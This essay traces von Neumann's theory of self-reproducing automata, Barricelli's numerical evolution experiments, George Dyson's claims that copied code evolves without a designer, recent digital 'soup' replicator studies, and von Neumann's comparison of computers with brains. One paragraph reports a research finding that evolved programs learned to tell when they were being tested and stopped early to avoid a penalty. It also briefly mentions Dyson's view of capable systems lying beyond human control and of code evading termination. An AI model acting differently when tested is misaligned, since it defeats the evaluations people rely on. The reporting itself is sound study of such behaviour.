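# George Dyson on von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and the comparison of computers with brains

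## Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, 1945 to 1957

A self-reproducing automaton is a machine that builds another machine like itself, along with the description the new machine needs to build the next one. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) gave the first rigorous account of how such a machine could work, in lectures and manuscripts from 1948 to 1953. A few years later he began *The Computer and the Brain*, a comparison of computers with nervous systems. He died before finishing either project. George Dyson, a historian of technology, draws on both in his view of artificial intelligence, in which copied code evolves without a designer and the most capable systems are outside human control.

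Dyson, born in 1953, grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, was a professor. Von Neumann's engineers had built one of the first electronic computers there. In an interview with Kelly (2012), in *Q&A*, Dyson recalled that children could not enter the computer building, but that he played and took things apart in a barn where the chief engineer, Julian Bigelow, kept surplus electronics. He left high school for the islands of British Columbia, where he worked on boats and lived in a house he had built 95 feet up a Douglas fir, partly to keep his distance from computers. He returned to them as a writer, with *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) and *Analogia* (2020). *Von Neumann's computer* (2012), a review in Physics World, called *Turing's Cathedral*, his history of the Princeton computer, "fascinating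 but flawed".

### The Princeton machine

In October 1945, von Neumann began looking for money to build the computer. The armed forces paid at first, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted calculations for the hydrogen bomb, soon became the main sponsor. *Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson 2005), an essay that preceded the book, recounts that when the machine started work in 1951, its memory consisted of 40 cathode-ray tubes. Each tube held a grid of 32 by 32 spots of charge, one bit to a spot. A "word" was the 40 bits at the same position in all 40 tubes, so the machine held 1,024 words, or 40,960 bits (about 5 kilobytes). Two 5-bit coordinates could identify any word, because 2⁵ is 32. The machine could fetch a word in 24 microseconds.

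It was a stored-program computer, meaning it kept instructions and data in the same memory. An instruction took 20 bits, 10 for the operation and 10 for the address of the word to operate on. The same string of bits could be an instruction or a quantity, depending only on whether the machine executed it or calculated with it, so a program could do arithmetic on its own instructions. To add up a hundred numbers, for example, a programmer could write a single "add" instruction and have the program increase the address inside it by one on every pass. Von Neumann told his Navy sponsors in 1946 that "this ability of the machine to modify its own orders" was one of the things that made coding difficult.

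Dyson calls data "numbers that mean things" and instructions "numbers that do things", and in his account the stored program removed the distinction between them. In *An Artificially Created Universe*, an extract from the 2012 book, he also compares the process to nuclear fission: 20 bits go into the memory, 40 come back, and a chain reaction follows. The comparison is loose, because a fetch returns a word that was already in the memory, which never holds more than 1,024 words. Dyson grants that the machine he describes was not the first computer, or even the second or third. His description of numbers is more accurate, because the same string of digits can be an order to carry out at one moment and an object to copy or alter at the next. Von Neumann's scheme for reproduction uses its description in both ways.

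### Why machines should get simpler, and what Turing offered

Von Neumann wanted machines far more complicated than the one in Princeton. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, say he studied reproduction and evolution for a practical purpose, to find general principles for designing immensely complex machines that could solve pressing scientific and engineering problems. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, instead emphasizes biology and the search for a logical account of what matter needs in order to evolve. Von Neumann's lectures go back and forth between organisms and machine tools, so both readings have some support. Copying was not the goal in either reading. Crystals grow by making more of the same, and von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, suggested reserving the term self-reproduction for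 things that can also pass on changes.

Ordinary manufacturing gives little reason to think a machine could reproduce itself. Von Neumann explained why in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948. If automaton A can build automaton B, then A must contain a complete description of B and the machinery to interpret that description and do the work. So A has to be more complicated than B, and in a series of machines building machines, each should be simpler than the one before. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann conceded that he had no exact definition of "complication", but he told an audience in Illinois the following year that he meant how involved an object's operations are, however intricate the object itself is.

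The solution came from the English logician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a computing machine as a box with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes marks on a tape one square at a time. A table determines everything the machine does by giving the next state, the movement of the tape and the mark to write for each combination of current state and mark read. Because the table is finite, it can also be written on a tape. Turing showed how to design a universal machine that reads any such table and then behaves like the machine the table describes. It can imitate a machine twice its own size because the additional complexity is on the tape.

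Turing's machines produce only marked tape, but von Neumann needed one that produces machines. He therefore imagined an unlimited supply of elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds, floating loose. He had to avoid parts with the powers of whole organisms, which would assume the answer, and parts the size of atoms, which would obscure the question with details of physics and chemistry. One version, from the summer of 1948, had eight kinds: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, an organ that welds and an organ that cuts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, pictures them drifting on the surface of a lake, where a machine recognizes the pieces it needs as they bump into it and joins them together. The tape is also made of girders, in a zigzag chain where a side girder at a joint represents a 1 and its absence a 0.

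### Builder, copier, controller, description

With these parts von Neumann sketched a universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine whose description it receives. Write I(X) for the description of a machine X. The design has three working units:

- A, the builder, follows I(X) and assembles X from the loose parts.
- B, the copier, duplicates I(X) mark by mark without interpreting it.
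- C, the controller, has A build X and B copy I(X), inserts the copy into X, and cuts X loose.

Call the three together D. Supplied with the description of any machine X, D behaves like this:

D + I(X) → D + I(X), and X + I(X)

Nothing in the design of A, B or C depends on what X is, so X may be D itself:

D + I(D) → D + I(D), and D + I(D)

There are now two machines, each with a tape, and either can begin again.

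Without the copier, the builder would have to make the offspring's tape from instructions, as it makes everything else, and the tape would have to include a description of itself. That description would need its own description, and so on forever. Von Neumann quantified the problem in a later version of the theory, where machines occupy squares on a grid. A machine that fills a rectangle of α by β squares needs a description at least 2αβ + 12 squares long, so it cannot hold a square-by-square plan of itself inside its own outline. In his scheme, I(D) describes only D. The copier treats the tape as a row of marks, and a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length. Von Neumann singled out copying as the step that breaks the rule that a maker must exceed what it makes. The definition is not circular, because D is complete before anyone writes I(D), and attaching the tape does not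 change D.

In the version from von Neumann's 1949 Illinois lectures, the builder uses up the tape it reads, and the copier makes two tapes from one. Burks, who edited the lectures, noticed that this leaves the parent without a tape, a problem solved by making three copies instead of two.

Von Neumann's design relied on a description stored on a tape, rather than having a machine inspect another machine and copy it directly. In 1949 his reason was mostly convenience, because a machine's parts connect in every direction and it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already dealt with, whereas a tape is linear. By the time of his 1952–53 manuscript he had a deeper reason. Inspecting a machine means prodding its parts, and a working machine reacts and changes under the inspection, while a tape does not. He also suspected, but did not prove, that a machine able to copy an active machine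 without a description would run into logical paradoxes of self-reference.

Cells use the same arrangement. They translate their DNA into proteins and also copy it without translating it. Rocha points out that von Neumann proposed the scheme before the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, though after the 1944 experiment that identified DNA as the carrier of heredity. Von Neumann himself compared his tape to genes, but he thought that a gene probably contains only some general cues, while the tape contains the whole plan.

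### Inherited change and the threshold

A machine that made only itself would be of no practical use. Von Neumann's remedy was to lengthen the tape so that it describes D plus some other device F:

D + I(D+F) → D + I(D+F), and D + I(D+F), and F

The machine reproduces itself and also builds another object, F, much as a gene copies itself and also leads to the production of an enzyme. F can be anything that can be built from the available parts.

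If one element changes at random, the effect depends on where it is. If the change is in the working parts of D, for instance in the controller, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly, but the tape is unaffected, so the damage is not inherited. If the change is in the stretch of tape that describes D, the builder follows a faulty plan and the offspring is probably sterile. If the change is in the description of F, it might turn a device that adds into one that subtracts. The core is intact, so the machine still reproduces, and every descendant carries the altered tape and makes the new device, F′, instead of F. Von Neumann called this the typical non-lethal mutation, and any evolution in his scheme depends on it.

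It also lets complication increase. F′ may be more elaborate than F, and a longer tape can describe a larger machine, while A, B and C stay the same. Freeman Dyson, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, made the point in 1979 that an evolving line needs only to modify and extend its instructions, not redesign its basic machinery. Von Neumann drew his idea of a threshold from this possibility of increasing complication. A machine below some minimum level of complication can make only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can make others as complicated or more so, and the process can become, in his word, "explosive".

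Von Neumann guessed that the threshold, counted in simple parts, lay "in the millions", but added that he had no good estimate. He argued that one kind of machine above the threshold would work, but he did not show that nothing smaller could, and in the later manuscript he said he did not claim that his constructions were the best or simplest possible. Pesavento notes in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) that Christopher Langton, a computer scientist, later showed that a machine can reproduce without being a universal constructor. Simpler machines can therefore reproduce, but this result does not bear on a threshold for open-ended growth in complexity, which Rocha takes von Neumann to have been seeking.

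Showing that complication can rise also does not show that it will. The manuscript lists five questions. Von Neumann promised positive answers to those about construction and reproduction, but he offered only a few remarks on the last, whether machines can evolve toward greater complexity and efficiency, because he had no settled meaning for "efficiency". He thought conflict between machines competing for space might drive a kind of natural selection, under conditions that "may be quite complicated". Complications did appear in a later experiment by Hasegawa at Dublin City University, which put a version of the architecture into Avida, a simulated world in which programs reproduce and mutate. The architecture was unstable there and degenerated surprisingly easily into plain copying, with no description to interpret. This was one implementation in one artificial world, but it shows that evolving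 programs can lose von Neumann's architecture.

### The cellular model

The floating parts were easy to picture but hard to specify exactly, because every weld and contraction needed its own rules. The geometry also explained little about the logic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested moving the problem onto a grid. Von Neumann's cellular model is an infinite sheet of squares, or cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, every cell takes a new state according to the same rule, which uses only the cell's present state and those of its four neighbors.

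Each cell can be in one of 29 states. One state is blank. Eight are ordinary wires, which point in one of four directions and either carry a pulse or do not. Eight more are special wires, whose pulses can turn ordinary wires and junctions back into blank cells. Four are junctions, which combine and split signals, and the other eight are passing states that a blank cell goes through as it becomes a wire or a junction. To build a machine, the constructor extends an arm of wires into a blank area and sends pulses down it that set the cells there one by one. The new machine has to stay inert until it is complete, or its finished parts would interfere with the rest. The parent then sends a pulse to start it. In this model, sliding a machine across the grid in one piece would be about as hard as reproducing it.

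Von Neumann started the manuscript in the fall of 1952 and put it aside about a year later, with the tape unit almost finished. Burks corrected the errors and completed the design for the 1966 book. Von Neumann had intended to go on to other models, including a continuous one, of which only the plan exists. It would have used differential equations of the kind that describe diffusion instead of cells and discrete time steps. In his commentary, Burks compares the relation between the continuous and cellular models to that between analog and digital computers.

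Nobody could run the cellular machine at the time. The usual estimate that the machine and its tape would cover about 200,000 cells comes from Kemeny's *Man Viewed as a Machine* (1955), a Scientific American article based on von Neumann's Princeton lectures. Producing one offspring would take at least twice that many. This estimate counts cells on a grid, so it can't be used to check the guess of millions of parts. Pesavento and Renato Nobili got a version working in 1994 and published it in 1995. They made it smaller and simpler by adding three states that let signals cross. The examples that come with Golly, a program for running cellular automata, now also include a complete self-replicating machine under the original 29-state rule.

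Pesavento did not think the machine he had built was a good model of a living thing. It is rigidly deterministic and cannot tolerate faults. Rocha replies that this brittleness is a property of the computer versions, not of the theory, which could accommodate a redundant code like the genetic code. That is right in principle, but von Neumann's design contains no such redundancy and no system for maintaining or repairing itself. He also left out energy, though at one stage he planned to bring it in later by adding a battery to the list of parts. He acknowledged to his Illinois audience that starting from ready-made parts with convenient properties meant throwing half the problem out of the window, possibly the more important half: why the molecules that living things use are the kind they are.

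Von Neumann argued that once a self-reproducing automaton exists, the ordinary rules of probability no longer apply to it, and in reasonable surroundings there will soon be many. His only explanation for the first one was "any peculiar accident". His own scheme begins with a finished constructor and a correct tape, both of which he supplied on paper. Nils Barricelli, who ran experiments on the Princeton computer from 1953, got around the problem of the first automaton by starting with numbers that his program already copied.

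## Dyson's case that copied code evolves without a designer, 1997 to 2012

Dyson makes copied code the starting point of machine evolution. He got the idea that machines might evolve from the English writer Samuel Butler, whose letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and he borrowed its title for his 1997 book. Butler later recalled reasoning that if people are only very intricate mechanisms, machines could become intricate enough to count as living, and that people were already doing their best to make them so. Dyson turned to his father for an account of what such machines might inherit and how.

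### Replication, reproduction and a double origin

Freeman Dyson, George Dyson's father, distinguished replication, which makes an exact copy, from reproduction, which makes a similar one. Molecules such as DNA replicate, while cells only reproduce. Today the two processes always go together, but he thought they might have been separate at first. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, an essay drawn from the book, sets out his hypothesis that life began twice, once with creatures that had a metabolism and divided into rough likenesses of themselves, and once with creatures that replicated exactly but had no metabolism. The second kind probably lived as parasites on the first, and modern cells would descend from the combination.

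If metabolism and replication are each unlikely, a single event that produces both is far less likely. If metabolism comes first and persists, replication can take millions of years to arrive. Freeman Dyson also took the division of every organism into protein and nucleic acid as prima facie evidence of two origins. This argument is weaker, since one origin followed by specialization could leave the same division. His son George cautiously wrote that the hypothesis "may or may not apply correctly" to life on Earth.

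George Dyson was less careful when he applied the dual-origin hypothesis to machines. He treated hardware as the metabolism and software as the replicator, and said the hypothesis predicts the spread of code through the world's computers. But engineers separated hardware from software on purpose, so their separation doesn't test a hypothesis about undirected origins.

Freeman Dyson's other idea was that a universal automaton lets evolution continue indefinitely because only the instructions have to change. This also applies to computers, where a line of programs could grow more complex for as long as there is memory to hold them. That removes one limit on their complexity, but it doesn't explain what would make them more complex.

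### Barricelli's universe of 512 numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993), a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, tried to come to Princeton in 1951, as soon as he heard about the computer. Visa trouble delayed him until January 1953. He worked at night, when the machine was not running defense calculations, and came back in 1954 and 1956.

Barricelli wanted a clean test of Darwin's theory. He argued in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* that an experimenter working with bacteria or viruses could never quite exclude other causes of change, whereas numbers have only the properties that the rules give them. He ran his first trials on graph paper. Each number *n* copied itself *n* squares to the right, or to the left if it was negative. When two numbers landed in the same square, a rule put a different number there, which served as a mutation. The numbers that survived best spread, but however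 often they mutated, they never became "anything more complex than plain numbers".

Barricelli thought single genes were in the same position, since most of those he considered had only two variants. But *n* genes with two variants each, joined in one organism, allow 2ⁿ combinations. This drew him to symbiogenesis, the theory that complex organisms arise when simpler ones merge, which the Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky had named in 1909. Dyson explains its appeal by comparing it with writing, where random words make a sentence far sooner than random letters do. Barricelli (2026), in *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, the English translation of his 1954 report on the first Princeton runs, already concluded that Darwin's principle alone could not start a process like biological evolution. His work on graph paper could not prove this. The numbers he used could not evolve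 further because, unlike von Neumann's tape, they could not get longer.

Barricelli's computer universe was a ring of 512 cells, each empty or holding an 8-bit number. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system at a workshop and give its central rule in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. A number *n* moves *n* cells along. If that cell already held another number *m*, *n* also puts a copy of itself *m* cells from where it started, and repeats this until it reaches a cell that was empty or one it has already used.

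Suppose there is a 4 in cell 10 and a −3 in cell 14. The 4 goes to cell 14, and because the −3 was there it also goes to cell 7, so one 4 becomes two. If cell 14 had been empty, the 4 would only have moved. If cell 14 had held another 4, both copies would have landed in the same cell. A number can therefore multiply only when different numbers are present.

Barricelli drew the starting numbers from a shuffled deck of playing cards. Groups of numbers soon formed whose members sustained one another, and he called these groups numerical symbioorganisms. One of his examples is a block of eight cells: 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. When the block is repeated side by side, it reappears five cells further along in each generation. Barricelli had written the rules, but Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* stresses that he did not know in advance which combinations would survive.

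Barricelli's experiments ran for more than 5,000 generations but repeatedly stalled. In 1953, single-number parasites multiplied faster than the larger groups and overran them, until he changed the rules so that the parasites could reproduce only once per generation. In addition, one simple variety would fill the whole ring within a few hundred generations, which ended collisions between different numbers and therefore all mutation. He called this "organized homogeneity". To break it, he used different mutation rules in different parts of the ring and ran several universes in parallel, swapping stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between them every 200 or 500 generations.

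Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, in which two groups exchanged numbers, although mutations were much more frequent. Barricelli concluded that sex mattered more to evolution than mutation did, but his rules favored that result because they made every number depend on its neighbors from the start. He also reported that damaged groups repaired themselves. Ashford and colleagues saw self-propagating patterns form again in their own runs, but they note that Barricelli lacked the resources to verify such properties rigorously. They only outline a test for self-repair.

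### A game, and a different starting point

Until 1959 the numbers did nothing except get copied. Barricelli then began using them as strategies for a board game called Tac Tix, on an IBM 704 in New York. When two groups of numbers competed for the same cell, a game decided which group got it. A fixed scheme translated sixteen consecutive numbers in each group into that group's strategy. Dyson sees the beginning of a body here, because the numbers now specified something other than themselves.

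Barricelli estimated that reaching the standard of a human beginner would take about 10,000 generations, or 80 hours of computing. The results differed from run to run, and in at least one a parasite stopped its host from improving. In 1963, on the larger Atlas computer in Manchester, the groups briefly reached beginner's level but got no further. Barricelli attributed this to limits on instructions and machine time. *From Idea to Reality* reports a different criticism from the media theorist Alexander Galloway, that the game was fixed in advance and could not evolve along with its players.

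Von Neumann had asked how parts that cannot reproduce could make up a machine that can. *From Idea to Reality* points out that Barricelli assumed reproduction and asked what would follow. A program he wrote did the copying in his experiments, applying the same rule to every number in the ring. His numbers also lacked the universal constructor's ability to read a description and build from it. In the game trials, Barricelli supplied the reading scheme and no mutation could change it, whereas von Neumann's machinery for reading the tape is described on the tape and can mutate with the rest. So the experiments Dyson relies on to show evolution in a computer lack the feature that his father, Freeman Dyson, thought made evolution open-ended.

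Von Neumann's published work on automata does not mention Barricelli. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, a talk given as *Turing's Cathedral* came out, Dyson (2012) wonders whether personal rivalry was the reason, then suggests a fear of alarming a public already frightened by "electronic brains." He offers no documentary evidence for either explanation and says he does not know what happened. Timing may explain the omission from the manuscript, since von Neumann put it aside around the fall of 1953 and the journal received Barricelli's first paper, in Italian, on December 30 of that year.

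### From order codes to the digital universe

Barricelli insisted that his numerical organisms were not alive in the usual sense. Dyson repeats the warning, then applies Barricelli's term to ordinary software. He compares the order codes, the basic instructions of the Princeton machine, to an alphabet. Programmers reused sequences that worked as subroutines, and collections of subroutines became programming languages. By the 1960s there were operating systems, which he calls "complex numerical symbioorganisms". IBM shipped 6,000 lines of code with its model 650 in 1954 and nearly 400,000 instructions with the first release of the OS/360 operating system in 1966.

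Microprocessors gave the same code millions of places to run. People carried it between them on floppy disks until networks made the disks unnecessary. In *CODE*, a 1998 dialogue with his literary agent John Brockman, Dyson said that the antitrust case against Microsoft distracted people from the growth of "multi-cellular forms of organization on the Net". He thought that with Windows on every chip and the chips communicating, computers were coming to resemble the cells of one animal. He told Brockman that code used to run and then stop, but on the Internet it could keep moving and might avoid being terminated by the local processor.

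At the time he called the analogy with organisms "highly tenuous", and it also gave little guidance about what to do. In *CODE II* (Simonyi and Farmer 1998), Charles Simonyi, Microsoft's chief software architect, remarked that he and the physicist Doyne Farmer had drawn two different metaphors from the analogy. They went on to disagree about whether an operating system resembles a public utility.

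By 2012 Dyson had dropped the caution. He said the digital universe, his name for all the code and data in the world's computers, was "not a metaphor" but a physical reality, and that it was growing by five trillion bits per second when he last checked. In *Turing's Cathedral* he went further, claiming that evolution in the digital universe now drives evolution in ours and that code "learned" to divide itself into packets and cross the network.

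Dyson is right that bits are physical states of machines and that they are copied. But the growing number of bits measures only storage, and storing many identical films would increase it without anything evolving. In a Wired interview, which a user reposted on a forum as *Awesome interview*, Dyson said that replicating code is not life, any more than replicating nucleotides is, though it sometimes leads to life. He is also inconsistent in the 2012 talk, where he calls the biological view of code "the accepted metaphor" a few sentences before denying that the digital universe is a metaphor, and later allows that digital organisms may not exist yet. Engineers designed the protocols that divide and reassemble the packets.

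### Who selects software?

In 1997 Dyson raised the obvious objection that people design, engineer and reproduce software, while programs do not copy themselves or face an impartial environment that selects among random variations. He replied that a program corresponds to a molecule of DNA rather than a whole organism, and DNA also needs a cell to supply the energy and machinery for copying. Even a single-celled organism, in Dyson's terms, hosts the replication of its genes and reproduces only an approximate likeness of itself. The dependence of most software on a host therefore strengthens the analogy.

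This is a good answer to the complaint that programs need help to be copied, but it doesn't address the complaint that people design them. An infected cell supplies the machinery that copies a virus, but it doesn't try to improve the virus. In the software industry Dyson describes, people also provided most of the new variants and much of the selection, because programmers tried to write better versions and buyers chose among them. Dyson's own figure of five thousand programmer-years to write and debug OS/360 supports this.

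Human choice does not rule out evolution, however. Farmers have chosen which plants to sow for thousands of years, and crops have evolved into forms that nobody designed in advance. Dyson's case is well supported when he describes software as a whole. John Backus, the main author of the programming language Fortran, observed that some programming systems succeeded because they would run on many machines, and the machines in turn needed the successful languages. Nobody planned which combinations would last. In that sense, nobody designed the population of programs, even though nearly every program in it had a designer.

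Because copied code depends on a host, people do most of the selecting, but there is seldom one person who intends the outcome. In 2012 Dyson proposed advertising as the main driver of code's evolution, because so much code existed to gather an audience. When code spreads by attracting attention and money, people's wants determine what gets copied. In 2005 he found a server whose only job was to keep out self-replicating code in the basement storeroom at the Institute for Advanced Study where construction of von Neumann's computer had begun. He took this as proof that Barricelli's experiment had succeeded. It also shows that administrators decide which code may be copied on their machines.

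### Replicators that nobody wrote

Experiments can test whether self-copying code can appear without an author, but Barricelli's could not settle the question because they began with copying already in place. Tierra, a well-known system by the biologist Thomas Ray in which programs competed for memory and processor time and evolved parasites, could not settle it either, because Ray started it with a replicator he had written by hand. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with those in which replicators arise unaided, and traces the second kind to John Koza, who found that random search could produce self-replicating programs in the language Lisp.

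The best-known recent attempt is by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in half. Since instructions and data shared the same bytes, as on the Princeton machine, a running program could overwrite itself or its partner. Although nothing rewarded copying, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

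To test whether a replicator had been present by chance at the start, the researchers ran 1,000 soups for only 128 rounds. Replicators took over in three. When the researchers planted a single working replicator, it took over in 22 percent of such short runs. Turning off random mutation made little difference to the full-length runs. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite one another.

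A follow-up from the same Google team revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a way to detect a replicator when it first appears, where the earlier work had noticed replicators only once they had taken over. They counted how many programs each method had to go through, on average, to find the first one:

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
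| Fresh random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Interaction did better than blind sampling but much worse than sampling from a better mix of bytes. Small random mutations, changing one byte in 200, also did better than the soup when they used the best mix, but they needed nearly a billion programs when all values were equally likely. The quick results thus depended partly on people who understood the language and favored the value 64 because it helps a program line up its copy with its partner's first byte.

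Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators must be built from smaller pieces that were copied earlier, which is close to what Barricelli and Dyson would expect. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but no longer took over. Merging parts therefore matters for how replicators spread in this system, but they can arise without it. The team still believes recombination is powerful in biology, and doubts that its soup is a good model of it.

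Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw them arise in several languages and in the code of a real processor, the Z80, but never in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

A program that can copy itself also need not do anything useful. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long, among 32 regions and gave each region its own polynomial to compute. A program that computed its polynomial correctly had a 100 percent chance of interacting with another program, minus a penalty for running slowly, and one that failed had a 30 percent chance. The system itself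 never copied programs. Programs that could both copy themselves and solve their problem evolved from random bytes. The first replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions and crowded out the problem solvers, but replicators that needed only a few bytes later displaced those first replicators.

Some programs evolved to behave differently when the system was testing them. One processor register held the test input during a test and zero during an interaction, and these programs used this difference to stop early in tests and avoid the penalty. Nobody had written this behavior into them, but the researchers had chosen the problems and the penalty that made it advantageous.

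Their results support one of Barricelli's remedies. Isolated regions solved only the simplest problems, but harder ones were solved when 5 percent of pairings could reach across regions, much as Barricelli had swapped numbers between universes. The results gave less support to his case for sex, since most of the dominant replicators that the team inspected by hand reproduced asexually, though the team did not study recombination systematically.

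Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system did the copying and programs had only to solve problems. Programs in this version solved more of the hard problems, since they could use all 32 bytes for the task and passed them on intact. Commercial software is closer to this version. Operating systems and networks copy it faithfully, and a word processor needs no instructions to copy itself. The experiment therefore supports Dyson's point about hosts, but that point makes the spontaneous origin of replicators less relevant to the software he was describing, which other systems have copied from the beginning.

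## The computer and the brain, and Dyson's turn to analog computing, 1958 to 2020

Dyson draws the rest of his view of AI from von Neumann's other unfinished project, the comparison of computers with brains. Yale had invited von Neumann to give a series of lectures in the spring of 1956, and he wrote most of the text while ill with bone cancer. In *The Computer & the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) called the work a "somewhat systematized set of speculations" about how a mathematician might approach the nervous system.

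### Neurons and vacuum tubes

In von Neumann's terms, an analog machine represents a number by a physical quantity, such as the angle of a disk or the strength of a current. A digital machine represents it by a set of markers, such as pulses that are either present or absent. By this definition a nerve cell looks digital. It either sends a pulse down its fiber or does not, and the pulse has nearly the same form whatever set it off. A neuron with two inputs that fires only when both are active performs the logical operation "and", while one that fires when either is active performs "or". Von Neumann therefore called the nervous system digital "prima facie", or at first sight, and compared its parts with those of the machines of his day:

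| | Nervous system | Large computer, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parts | about 10 billion neurons | 3,000 to 30,000 tubes or transistors |
| Time before a part can respond again | about 0.015 seconds | 0.1 to 1 millionth of a second |
| Volume per part | about 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ (transistors) |
| Power per part | about 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts (transistor) to 10 watts (tube) |
| Precision | 2 to 3 decimal digits | 10 to 12 decimal digits |
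| Memory | 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits | 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits |

Neurons were 100 million to a billion times better than machine components on size and power, but 10,000 to 100,000 times slower. Dividing the first factor by the second, von Neumann estimated that nervous tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many operations as the same volume of machinery in the same time. He expected brains to do many things at once and machines to do few. He warned that parallel and serial arrangements are not always interchangeable, because a step that depends on another's result must wait for it.

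The memory figure is the weakest in the table. Von Neumann assumed that each of the 10 billion neurons takes in 14 impressions a second for 60 years, and that the brain never erases any of them. He admitted that nobody knew where the brain's memory was or what it consisted of. In his foreword to the 2012 edition, the inventor Ray Kurzweil rejected the estimate because people remember only a small fraction of their experience. He also thought the rate of 14 a second was at least a thousand times too low, so his two corrections would change the estimate in opposite directions.

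By the time of the 2000 edition, microchips had removed the neuron's size advantage, and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put its speed disadvantage closer to a factor of 10 million. The estimate of 10 billion neurons is still within Kurzweil's range of 10 to 100 billion. But von Neumann suspected that a neuron functions as more than one component, and he thought that counting synapses, the junctions between neurons, might raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100. The Churchlands' figure of about 10¹⁴ synapses raises it by a factor of 10,000. Supercomputers now run many processors in parallel, which weakens von Neumann's contrast between parallel brains and serial machines.

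### A statistical language

The low precision of neurons puzzled von Neumann. In a long calculation, later steps magnify the errors of earlier ones. If each step enlarges an error by only 5 percent, 425 steps enlarge it about a billionfold, which is why computers carry 10 or 12 digits to get an answer accurate to three. The nervous system handles very complicated tasks, so by the same reasoning it ought to be just as precise. Von Neumann thought this conclusion worth working out because of its "absolute implausibility".

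Nerves mostly convey the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second. This pulse-frequency coding limits precision to two or three digits, but it makes the message hard to damage. If 100 pulses in a fixed interval stand for the value 100, losing one changes the value by only 1 percent. Binary needs only seven digits for the same value, 1100100, but losing the leading digit leaves 100100, or 36. Von Neumann concluded that the nervous system gives up arithmetical precision in return for logical reliability.

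That reliability requires many pulses. Von Neumann estimated that 1 percent precision takes about 100, so a single fiber firing 200 times a second would need half a second to convey one value. He suggested that relations between the pulses in different fibers might also carry information. Digital codes can tolerate errors too. In his foreword, Kurzweil describes sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote. Applied to 1100100, this takes 21 digits, far fewer than 100 pulses, and still gives the right value if any one digit is wrong.

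If the brain's signals are this coarse, its calculations must be short, or errors would overwhelm them. Von Neumann's example was the retina, which reorganizes an image in only three successive synapses. He inferred that the brain's logic and mathematics must differ in structure from the logic and mathematics people write down. Written mathematics might be a secondary language, built on the one the brain uses. He compared it to a "short code", his term for instructions that make one computer imitate another. His argument rules out long chains of exact arithmetic as the brain's basic method, but it doesn't show what language the brain uses instead.

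Pulse-frequency coding also doesn't make the brain an analog machine. Von Neumann classed its use in computers as "mixed", because it represents each number in a partly analog and partly digital way. In the body he saw the two kinds of process alternating. Digital nerve pulses make a muscle contract or a gland release a chemical, which are analog events. Receptors inside the body then sense the result and send new pulses. He also considered genes digital, while the enzymes they cause cells to make belong to the analog side. He knew that real neurons were more complicated than simple switches, but still thought the nervous system was probably "primarily digital".

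Later readers have put more weight on the analog side. The Churchlands call the brain "a massively parallel analog machine" and credit von Neumann with the suggestion. Understanding Society's blog post *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) points out that he represented the neuron as a digital device and that the Churchlands summarize him differently. The Churchlands' reading has some basis, since von Neumann headed his discussion of pulse rates "Not Digital but Statistical". But "statistical" describes how a message carries meaning, and such a message can still consist of all-or-nothing pulses.

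### From exact addresses to matching

Dyson quoted these statistical passages in his 2005 essay, written after a visit to Google. He was interested in how a system finds the things it works on. A conventional computer relies on exact memory addresses, and one misplaced bit can halt a program. In a cell, molecules drift until they meet others that fit. Dyson paraphrased the cell's instructions as "DO THIS with the next copy of THAT which comes along". The cell needs no numbered locations or central clock, which he thought made it far more robust.

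Engineers had long considered building computers that work this way. In 1965 Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer of the Princeton computer, wrote about ways to bring items from memory into a calculation without generating an address for each one. Some network routers later used content-addressable memory, which finds an item by what it contains. Dyson saw search engines as the first widespread use of this principle, because a person supplies words and gets back matching pages, wherever they are stored. He expected programs to start finding one another in the same way.

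A search engine, as Dyson recognized, adds this ability on top of ordinary computers. These still fetch every page by an exact address. Matching has since become central to AI in another form. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a step called attention compares numerical patterns to determine which earlier words to draw on, and it also runs on memory with exact addresses.

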